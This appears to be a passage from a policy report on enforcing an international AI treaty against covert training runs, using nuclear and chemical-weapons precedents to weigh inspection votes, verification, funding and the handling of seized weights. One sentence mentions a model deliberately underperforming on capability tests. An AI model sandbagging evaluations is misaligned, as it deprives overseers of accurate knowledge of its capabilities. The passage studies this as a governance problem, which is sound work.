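Heavier American and European sanctions on oil and banking then helped bring about the nuclear deal of July 2015. Iran agreed to use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, to hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in gas form, and to accept intrusive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. The IAEA and the other governments reported that Iran kept to the deal until July 2019. Sanctions give a state little reason to make concessions if it expects them to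 return whether or not it complies.

### Iran since the finding of June 2025

Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits, and in February 2021 it ended the additional monitoring. It also failed to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, when the Board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% normally used in weapons.

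On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. Iran replied that day by announcing another enrichment plant. The Board had not yet decided when to report the case to the Security Council, because the governments that proposed the resolution wanted to give Iran a last chance to cooperate. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next morning, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June.

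UN sanctions on Iran returned through a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal called snapback. Any participant could notify the Security Council of a serious violation. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions suspended, which any permanent member could veto. If no resolution passed, the old sanctions automatically returned, so a permanent member could not use its veto to protect a violator, as it normally can.

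Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions were legally back in force 30 days later, on 27 September, despite opposition from two permanent members of the Security Council. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and restrict the ballistic missile programme, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

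The design did not stop opponents from blocking enforcement afterwards. Russia and China say that the UN sanctions on Iran lapsed in October 2025. The Security Council committee that should oversee the sanctions did not meet in its first year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The two countries also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of its mandate. Every UN member is supposed to apply the sanctions, but no UN body is checking whether they do.

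On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a wider war. In June, President Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum agreeing that Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement. Reuters reported in *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was soon working out how inspections would restart. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and fighting resumed.

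The IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). By then Iran had been through two bombing campaigns and the return of UN sanctions, so the referral carried little further threat.

### What inspectors could see in Iran in late 2026

Before the June 2025 strikes, inspectors knew fairly precisely how much declared uranium Iran had. The IAEA estimated the stock enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms and had verified all but eight kilograms of it, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). France's UN ambassador has said that this would be enough for about ten nuclear devices.

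By November 2026, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which accounts for three of the 22 facilities on Iran's declared list. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors checked the plant's nuclear material and prepared to monitor the transfer of its spent fuel to new storage, according to the text of Grossi's latest report published by the Iranian site Tabnak. Iran did not let them into any other site they asked to see.

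The IAEA had no information on the size or location of Iran's uranium stockpile. It could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because in 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them. It also did not know the exact location of the enrichment plant that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and nobody from the agency has ever seen the plant, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*.

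Commercial satellite images fill a small part of the gap. Early in 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images do not show what the vehicles were carrying. American intelligence officials testified in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran diverted uranium to weapons, but it has not concluded that Iran did so.

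Iran says the danger of further attacks makes normal inspections impossible. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued on 29 November that the agency could not demand access to threatened sites while refusing to condemn strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents access. Iran benefits from uncertainty about its stockpile, but its fear of further strikes is reasonable after two campaigns in nine months.

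### Whether bombing slowed the programmes

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating. They knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to a think-tank estimate reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). No UN penalty had caused a physical setback this large. However, the strikes also caused inspectors to lose track of the material most useful for a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) identified tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible place to rebuild.

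Whether a strike gains time overall depends on what the target does next, which may take years to find out. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) used newly available Iraqi sources to examine this for Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. It found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the strike. The reactor was under IAEA inspection with French technicians on site, so Iraq would have had trouble diverting plutonium from it. The usual Israeli account, by contrast, is that the attack kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb in the 1980s.

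The attack closed the plutonium route to a bomb, but it also persuaded the leadership to start a secret programme with far more money and staff. Iraq switched to uranium enrichment, which was harder and slower but easier to hide, and by 1991 the country was close to being able to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer therefore calls the effects mixed. The study seriously weakens the claim that the attack ended the danger. It does not prove that the attack made an Iraqi bomb more likely, because nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, particularly during his long war with Iran.

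Israel's bombing of a secret Syrian reactor in September 2007 was more successful. Syria, which had bought the design from North Korea and had little expertise of its own, never rebuilt. The contrast suggests that a strike works best against a project its owner cannot easily replace.

In this respect, a large AI cluster is like Osirak if the country can buy or make more chips, and like the Syrian reactor if it cannot. The engineers would keep their knowledge in either case. After losing a conspicuous data centre, a developer would also have good reason to spread its remaining chips among smaller buildings, where satellites are much less likely to find them.

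### What studies of treaties and sanctions found

The four cases are famous partly because enforcement went badly, so they may give too gloomy an impression. Steven Hoffman and colleagues looked at treaties much more widely in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They collected 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and pooled the results of the best 82.

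Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design choice that showed potential to make treaties in these latter fields more effective.

This gives some support to those who want penalties in an AI treaty, but it is not strong evidence that penalties would work, because governments choose which treaties to join and may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply. There are also few security treaties to study statistically. The success of trade treaties is easier to explain. If one country illegally raises a tariff, both countries can see it, and the other can raise its own in response. Trager's plan to punish poor AI regulation with lost trade would have some of this advantage, but a training cap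 without trade penalties would be more like the treaties that had disappointing results.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why sanctions may be more effective than their record suggests. The governments most afraid of sanctions never start a weapons programme, so they are never sanctioned. Those that do start one expect to withstand the penalty, so sanctions seem to fail.

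Miller studied how American nonproliferation sanctions affected nuclear weapons programmes around the world from 1950 to 2000, using a new list of the sanctions and detailed histories of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that required sanctions against countries acquiring certain nuclear technology, which made the threat more believable. From then on, countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to begin a weapons programme. Sanctions did not stop programmes that were already under way. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection and trade, gave up their programmes under American pressure.

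Other things also changed in the late 1970s, including the spread of the NPT, so the laws may not be the only cause. But the pattern fits North Korea, which traded little with the United States and continued its nuclear program, and Iran, which depended on selling oil and eventually negotiated. A credible threat to cut off chips might keep many middle-sized countries from trying a covert training run, though probably not the United States or China.

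### Which tools could act within weeks

Most of the delay in these cases came between discovery and penalty. The fastest examples of each step are a better guide to what would be possible against a training run.

| Tool | Fastest example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Formal finding by a treaty body | Iraq, 1991 | About 3 weeks after soldiers fired on inspectors |
| Loss of voting rights | Syria, 2021 | 4 years after the attacks, 9 months after the order to comply |
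| Suspension of a treaty | General rule | 3 months' notice, less if urgent |
| Countermeasure | Air France dispute, 1978 | 4 weeks to order the ban |
| New Security Council sanctions | North Korea, 2006 | 5 days after the nuclear test |
| Automatic return of old sanctions | Iran, 2025 | 30 days after the notification |
| Military strike | Syria, 2017 | 3 days after the attack |

On paper, every tool in the table except the loss of voting rights could start within the three months or so that a large training run lasts. But the quickest examples are misleading because they followed a nuclear test and a gas attack, public events that left little doubt something serious had happened. The visible signs of a training run are heat and high electricity use. Governments would have to spend part of the three months establishing what the chips were doing, and they might not receive intelligence about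 the run until halfway through.

A penalty can also take effect without stopping the training run. Snapback took 30 days, and trade sanctions would do little to disrupt a data centre that already had its chips. If investigators discovered a three-month run after six weeks and triggered snapback the same day, the sanctions would begin about two and a half weeks before training finished. They would be useful for making the next government more cautious.

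The tools most likely to interrupt a training run cut off the computation directly, either by locking the violator out of rented chips or by letting a chip licence expire, though no such licensing system is in widespread use. If the violator owns ordinary chips at a site it controls, its rivals are left with sabotage or bombing, and the Iranian case shows that bombing can hinder later inspections.

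Governments could also agree in advance on what a suspect must do while the dispute continues. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* proposes that the Security Council adopt a general resolution before any crisis. If the IAEA then found a state in non-compliance and the state failed to correct the problem, it would have to suspend enrichment and other sensitive work, with no new vote needed. An AI treaty could require an accused state to switch off a suspect cluster until inspectors had seen it. Refusing would be a second violation, and one much easier to detect, since satellite images can often show whether a large site's cooling equipment is running. The other members could then impose penalties without first proving what the chips had computed.

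This would probably be fast enough for a run that lasts months. It would not help against the runs that MIRI's draft treaty would ban, which 10,000 chips can finish in 2.3 days. No penalty in the record began that quickly. Even the missile strike on the Syrian airbase took three days, although the evidence was on television. For such short runs, governments would need monitoring equipment already inside the data center, or they would have to accept that punishment would come after the model existed.

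Automatic penalties also give a great deal of power to whoever can trigger them. Snapback worked in 2025 because three governments could start it alone, and Russia and China have since refused to recognise the result, partly on the ground that those three had broken the deal themselves. The owner of an AI data centre could lose weeks of work to a false alarm, and a rival might raise one for that reason.

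## Who should decide that a violation has occurred

Even an automatic penalty needs somebody to decide that a state has broken the rules. For a covert training run, that means judging chip records, satellite images and informants' reports within a few weeks, while the accused government probably denies everything. The designers of an oversight body have to settle who votes, what counts as evidence, who inspects and who pays for inspections. The voting rule matters most, because a state that can block an inspection could avoid being found in violation even if it hid its chips poorly.

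### Voting for an inspection

MIRI's draft treaty requires consensus, so either the United States or China can block a challenge inspection of itself or a friendly country, even if the technical body's analysis points to a violation. The rule protects each of them from inspections meant to harass or spy, and they might not sign the treaty without it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Members may vote to stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats on the Council, any nine of the other 39 members can ensure that the inspection proceeds by abstaining.

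Yet the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had asked for a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, and there is no sign of a request since that update. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom chose a milder procedure and formally asked Russia for clarification, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, and France wrote to the Council again in May.

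Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. If the violator cleans up the site before inspectors arrive, the inspectors' report will make the violator look innocent. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. If the Council later decides that the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay part of the cost. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explored the option after the Douma attack, which killed about 43 people, but no government requested an inspection.

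Governments have also had easier options, such as asking the OPCW for improvised missions, which they have done in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, mostly with the host's agreement. The OPCW's staff cannot make up for governments' reluctance, because only member states can start an investigation, as the director-general reminded the Council in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

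A consensus rule lets an accused power protect itself. The chemical weapons rule removes that protection but still needs a government willing to make an accusation. An AI treaty could avoid the need for an accusation by requiring an inspection whenever a country's chip register differed from manufacturers' sales records by more than a set amount. It could also require inspections of some sites chosen at random. Nobody would have to reveal a source, and the inspected country would have less reason to take offence.

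Two rivals can also allow inspections without a vote. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, describes how Soviet inspectors watched a missile plant in Utah under the INF Treaty of 1987 while Americans checked trucks leaving a Soviet one. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, without any council's approval. The yearly quota limited both harassment and spying. MIRI's draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, so it could drop the need for approval. This would probably work better between Washington and Beijing than a vote in which each has a veto.

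Small practical obstacles can stop an inspection too. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not named the airports or ports that inspectors should use, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies for the inspectors' equipment, although the treaty requires both. Even a cooperative host can legally wait 108 hours after a challenge team lands before letting it into the suspected site. In that time, 10,000 H100s could almost finish two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

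### Voting on guilt and penalties

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, and none has a veto. It finds a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting, and abstentions do not count. It made such findings against North Korea in 1993 over China's vote, and against Iran in 2025 over the votes of China and Russia. Thirteen seats go to countries chosen mainly for their nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22. An AI body could similarly reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power without giving any of them a veto.

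The Board's freedom is easier to accept because its findings have little effect by themselves, and serious penalties require action by the Security Council. A permanent member can veto a penalty against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, called for "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the UN, refused. The proposal suited the United States, which had the bomb and a reliable majority. It has neither advantage in AI today, and neither power seems likely to let other countries decide whether it has broken the rules.

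| Decision | Votes needed | Can the accused block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, MIRI's draft | All Council members | Yes, if it is on the Council |
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | None, but 31 of 41 can stop it | No |
| Short-notice inspection, INF Treaty | None, up to a yearly quota | No |
| Non-compliance finding, IAEA Board | Majority of those voting | No |
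| New UN sanctions | 9 of 15, with no veto | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
| Trade ruling, World Trade Organization | None, but all members together can stop it | No |

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how a powerful country can get around a strict voting rule. Since 1995, a WTO ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. From 2017, the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case, and a country that lost could file an appeal that nobody would decide. Russia and China have used a similar method against the UN sanctions on Iran by rejecting candidates for the panel of experts. An AI treaty that removed the veto over findings should therefore also let judges and inspectors stay in their posts until members agree on replacements.

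The required majority can rise with the harm a mistaken decision would do. A mistaken inspection may expose some secrets and interrupt work for a few days, so one government or a small group should be able to start one. A mistaken finding could make a country lose its supply of chips, which justifies a larger majority, perhaps two-thirds of members excluding the accused. A vote to use force should be harder still to pass. MIRI's draft has this order partly backwards, since one member can take Protective Actions on its own evidence but needs the whole Council's consent to send inspectors.

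### Evidence from intelligence services

An oversight body without its own satellites or spies would depend heavily on governments that have them. This can work well. At a closed meeting in February 1993, the IAEA's head showed American satellite pictures of suspected waste sites in North Korea to the agency's Board. The agency already had suspicious plutonium samples, so the two kinds of evidence supported each other.

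Governments can also supply bad evidence. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency soon found that they were forgeries. An AI body would need enough experts of its own to check whether a leaked training log or a photograph of a server hall is genuine, since both are much easier to fake now.

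The accused also needs a chance to answer, but intelligence services normally share secrets on condition that the recipient not pass them on without permission. Iran complained for years that it could not have copies of documents the IAEA was using to question it about weapons research. One reasonable rule would let secret intelligence justify an inspection but base findings only on evidence that the body has confirmed and the accused has seen.

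A country could also investigate a suspected violation itself and have outsiders check its work. In November 2026, Ukraine published a report concluding that Russia was using riot-control agents on the battlefield, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. OPCW staff confirmed that the report's methods met their standards, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain still wanted the OPCW itself to identify those responsible. But Ukraine could investigate on its own territory, while a government accusing a rival of covert training would rarely have access to the chips.

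### How the inspectors in Iraq lost trust

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991, borrowed most of its experts from governments, which often kept paying them, and used an American spy plane. Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, so the inspectors had good reason to accept help. From 1996 they eavesdropped on Iraqi communications to learn how officials moved and concealed evidence. They needed national intelligence services to supply equipment and decode the recordings, and in 1998 the United States took over much of the operation.

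In January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to collect intelligence for its own campaign against Saddam Hussein. In March, the *Post* added that American agents had hidden listening devices in the inspectors' video-monitoring system without telling the UN. Some of the intercepted messages came from the units that protected Saddam and helped to hide weapons. American and British aircraft had bombed such units in December 1998. The US government maintained that it had been helping the inspectors do their job.

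Iraq had stopped cooperating before the newspaper reports appeared, but the reports gave credibility to a complaint Iraq had made for years and made it much harder for UNSCOM's supporters to send it back to Iraq. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. The new commission's inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them information in return.

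Under MIRI's draft treaty, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, contrary to Blix's rule. At least this sharing is open and applies to both countries, so neither could claim that the other had deceived it. It looks worse to a third country, which would be admitting inspectors who report to two foreign intelligence services. A compromise would be to give both powers only the verdict and the evidence behind it.

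### Three inspections or seven

Even honest inspectors learn things beyond what they came to check. Mark Daley discussed this problem in August 2026 in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence. He begins with the dispute over inspections that kept underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the superpowers discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. In Daley's account, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and the two sides also disputed other details.

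The difference between three and seven visits depends on what else the inspectors know. If a country has 70 suspicious events in a year and inspectors choose at random, seven visits give them a 10% chance of checking any particular event, and three give them about 4%. If other evidence has narrowed the list to ten, the chances rise to 70% and 30%. Good intelligence can partly make up for a small quota, although some governments have much better intelligence than others.

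Daley mainly argues that solving one problem of AI verification can make another worse. Restricting inspectors' access protects secrets but leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home can then point to that doubt and demand more access, which would expose more secrets. Better AI tools help monitors spot a forbidden training run, but they also help monitors work out secrets from harmless-looking records.

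He draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to check compliance can also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and clearly military, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector checking what a fermenter produces may also learn valuable commercial secrets.

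A large computing cluster is as hard to move as a silo, but like a fermenter it can do many kinds of work. To confirm the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how busy they are and how they are connected. The answers could also show how quickly the country can assemble computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support its armed forces.

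Even brief confirmations, taken together, may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips may show how reliable a country's equipment is. A rival could combine this information with data on power use, job advertisements and chip deliveries to estimate when the next model will arrive. It could also store the data and analyse it again later with better AI.

Daley thinks a modest agreement might still be possible, in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed size and let monitors check it. Neither would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. An undeclared run above that size would be a violation regardless of what the model could do. A violation would therefore be much easier to establish than under a ban on dangerous AI, which would require the oversight body to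 judge whether the model was dangerous.

National laws would have to require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare a narrow set of these records with chip inventories and ask for limited access to a site if they did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand which breaches were serious and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host chips would have to cooperate, because a developer could otherwise move part of a training run abroad.

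Monitoring would also need what Daley calls "filterability". The system has to separate information about compliance from everything else, because a promise by inspectors to ignore unrelated secrets is not enough. It also has to let the inspected country check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley thinks no one has yet proved that such a system would work against a hostile state.

The agreement would also fail if either side expected a small lead to become permanent. Early warning helps the country that is behind, so a leading country that expected a decisive victory would have little reason to give it. President Trump's view that whoever wins in superintelligence wins overall suggests that the US government may expect a small lead to become permanent.

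### Checking a run without revealing it

Researchers have proposed a way to confirm the size of a declared training run while revealing very little else. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy and of the data used since the last one. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the file, but it changes completely if anyone alters the file. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random. A sealed computer that both sides have examined loads the saved copies, checks their fingerprints and repeats the training between them. Inspectors see only whether the results agree.

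Suppose the developer saved 10,000 copies and falsified 1% of the intervals between them. If inspectors repeated 300 intervals, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one false interval. The checks would add only about 3% to the computation. Chips often give slightly different results when they repeat the same work, so the sealed computer has to allow small differences, and a clever developer might be able to hide something within that margin.

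Harack and colleagues were fairly hopeful about verification in data centres, even though they assumed that developers could split training among small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly and that armed forces would use AI for secret work. They were much less hopeful about rules for AI-enabled weapons.

The method addresses part of Daley's problem. It hides the model, the data and the training techniques from the inspectors, but the timing of the checks still shows when the developer is working. Reporting results every three months would conceal this, but a short run could then finish before the first report. The sealed computer is another weak point, since a secret flaw in its chips could let one side read the other's files or fake the results.

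The START treaty of 1991 is a precedent for sharing this kind of technical data. Scher and colleagues recount that it required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted in flight tests, and any equipment needed to play it back. Both sides knew exactly what they were giving up. So would the parties to an AI agreement with a fixed list of records, although nobody can be sure what a future AI could infer from those records. None of these methods can reveal a cluster that the developer never declared.

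### From OpenAI's proposal to Martin and Kelly's model

The idea of an IAEA for AI became prominent in spring 2023, when OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one for superintelligence (Klein and Patrick, 2024). The proposed authority would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and limit how companies use the resulting systems.

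In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed dividing the work among several institutions. A commission would establish what scientists know about the risks. A separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its design would draw on aviation and financial regulation as well as the IAEA. Other bodies would distribute the benefits of AI and research its safety.

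Later proposals disagree about how much power to give the central body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency that would coordinate and monitor national regulators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a network of government AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager) considers a far more radical option, an international monopoly on advanced AI. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, because any other advanced project would be illegal, but countries would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty. The paper also finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

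Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, would start with a small UN unit that tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. He points out that an atomic agency looked politically impossible in 1953, yet the IAEA was operating four years later. This suggests that an international body could be set up quickly, but the IAEA is a weak precedent for enforcement, because an AI body would have to inspect the two leading powers from the start. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to an agency that promoted civilian nuclear power and inspected other countries, and neither opened its weapons programme to the inspectors.

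Critics also doubt that inspectors would have anything useful to measure. According to Minval Politika's translation of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, nuclear material is far easier to track than the components of AI, and private companies build most AI, whereas governments built the bomb. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium is as useful in a bomb today as it was in 1960, but a developer can train a much more capable model with 10²⁵ FLOP than it could three years ago.

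To deal with this, Scher and colleagues would have the technical body test models trained below the legal limit and lower the limit if they became too capable. This would help, but the body would learn that its limit was too high only after somebody had trained a dangerous model. The tests could also miss some capabilities, especially if a model performed worse on purpose.

Another reply is that the IAEA cannot measure what matters most either, which is a government's intention to build a bomb. The agency asks for an explanation when its figures for nuclear material do not match, and an AI body could do the same with chip-hours. This is a good argument for a duty to declare large training runs, which depends only on counting chip-hours, but it does not help a body that has to certify a permitted run as safe.

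In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) propose supervising how companies work, which avoids the problem of measuring capability. They argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can find out whether a company carried out a required safety test even if nobody fully understands the finished model. But the auditor has to know that the project exists, so audits would have to be combined with chip tracking to uncover a covert run.

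Some of the IAEA's methods do not depend on weighing uranium. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's verification tools one by one for use on AI. Scher and colleagues report that the agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in place, which show whether anybody has moved or opened something. Inspectors could use both on racks of chips without knowing anything about the model.

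The body's mandate also has to cover companies. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW knows a great deal about chemical weapons but cannot make an AI company disclose whether its model helps people build them. A treaty would have to oblige each government to pass a law giving the inspectors access to companies. The mandate should probably also be narrow. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single agency for every AI problem would struggle to manage its members' competing priorities. Members who disagreed about copyright or military AI could also hold up work on covert training.

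### Members, staff and money

Taiwan complicates membership because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets IAEA inspectors in under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Beijing has tolerated this, though it might object more strongly to an arrangement covering an industry it depends on.

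Members also have to decide whether a suspected violator can help run the body. In November 2026, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Elections let members keep a suspect away from decisions without formally convicting it. Excluding the United States or China this way would not be practical, because they would probably leave the body. It would be more realistic to bar an accused member from voting on its own case.

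Inspectors who work for the body have less reason to favour their home country than staff on loan from a government, as UNSCOM's experience suggests. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years of service, and its management complains that it loses expertise as a result. Since November 2024 it has been able to rehire former inspectors, with good results. A time limit might do less harm in AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly, but the body would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Governments can also undermine an inspectorate by rejecting individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the most experienced IAEA inspectors assigned to the country. A treaty could allow each state only a few such refusals.

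Members can also weaken an oversight body by not paying their contributions. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), the OPCW's director-general asked all divisions to pause operations from 1 December 2026 because members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that the United States owed most of its contribution of roughly €17 million. The body proposed in MIRI's draft would be even more vulnerable, since only Council members would pay its regular budget. If the United States and China each paid half, either could severely disrupt inspections by missing a single payment.

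A fee on chips would spread the cost more widely. At $10 a year for each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, it would raise about $200 million, more than twice the OPCW's budget. Manufacturers could collect several years' fees when they sold a chip, so a government under investigation could not quickly cut off the money.

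## What to do with the models and research that are seized

After a government or an oversight body stops a covert training run, it has to decide what to do with what the run produced. Model weights and methods are harder to confiscate than chips because the violator may keep a copy.

### What an enforcer can take

A three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16, those chips would cost about $1 billion. Losing them would cost a company about a thousand times as much as California's largest fine for a single violation, and would keep it from trying again soon. However, the violator may have rented the chips from a cloud company that knew nothing about the run. A court could reasonably let that company keep its chips under closer monitoring.

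The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model take up one terabyte. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 13 minutes. MIRI's draft treaty gives a government 24 hours to open a suspected site after the Council approves an inspection, and in that time the owner could make more than a hundred copies. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site but does not mention cutting the site's network connections.

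Even if an enforcer removed all 32,000 chips from the data centre, a violator with a copy of the weights could still run the finished model, though only for a few users. The weights fit in the memory of 13 H100s, and the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring. Stopping a run early helps more, because half-trained weights are less useful and the violator would need new chips to finish training.

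Code is even easier to copy than weights. The most valuable methods may fit in a few pages that the engineers remember, and what staff know cannot be confiscated. Training data is bulkier, at perhaps 120 terabytes for 30 trillion tokens, but developers collect much of it from the public internet and could do so again. Internal documents are mainly useful as evidence.

### Destroying, sealing, studying or sharing a model

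If the enforcer destroys the weights, nobody can steal them from it, and it gains nothing from the seizure except an end to the training run. But it can destroy only the copies it knows about. If another copy exists, governments will have destroyed their best means of finding out what it can do. Destruction also can't be reversed if the seizure was a mistake, so an honest developer could permanently lose a model that cost at least $140 million in computing.

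Inspectors could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key among several custodians. Suppose there are five, and any three can open the file together. If each has a 5% chance of losing its part to a thief over ten years, the chance that thieves obtain at least three parts is about 0.1% if the thefts are independent. The real risk is higher because one intelligence agency might target all five. Sealing a model preserves the evidence for an appeal and allows the model to be used later, once people know how to do so safely. But governments that locked a model away in peacetime might be tempted to vote to open it during a war.

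Testing a seized model before sealing or destroying it could show how dangerous it is and whether the oversight body should lower its training threshold. If copies may be circulating, network defenders would also want to know which attacks the model can carry out. Researchers could work on isolated machines and release only their conclusions, but they would still learn things they could use elsewhere, and a sufficiently capable model is risky to run at all.

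Sharing the model would erase the violator's lead, and everyone could benefit if the model were good at, say, designing drugs. Under a ban, though, sharing spreads what the ban forbids. It also rewards the violation, because a developer who believed in its method could expect a sufficiently impressive result to become legal for everyone, including itself.

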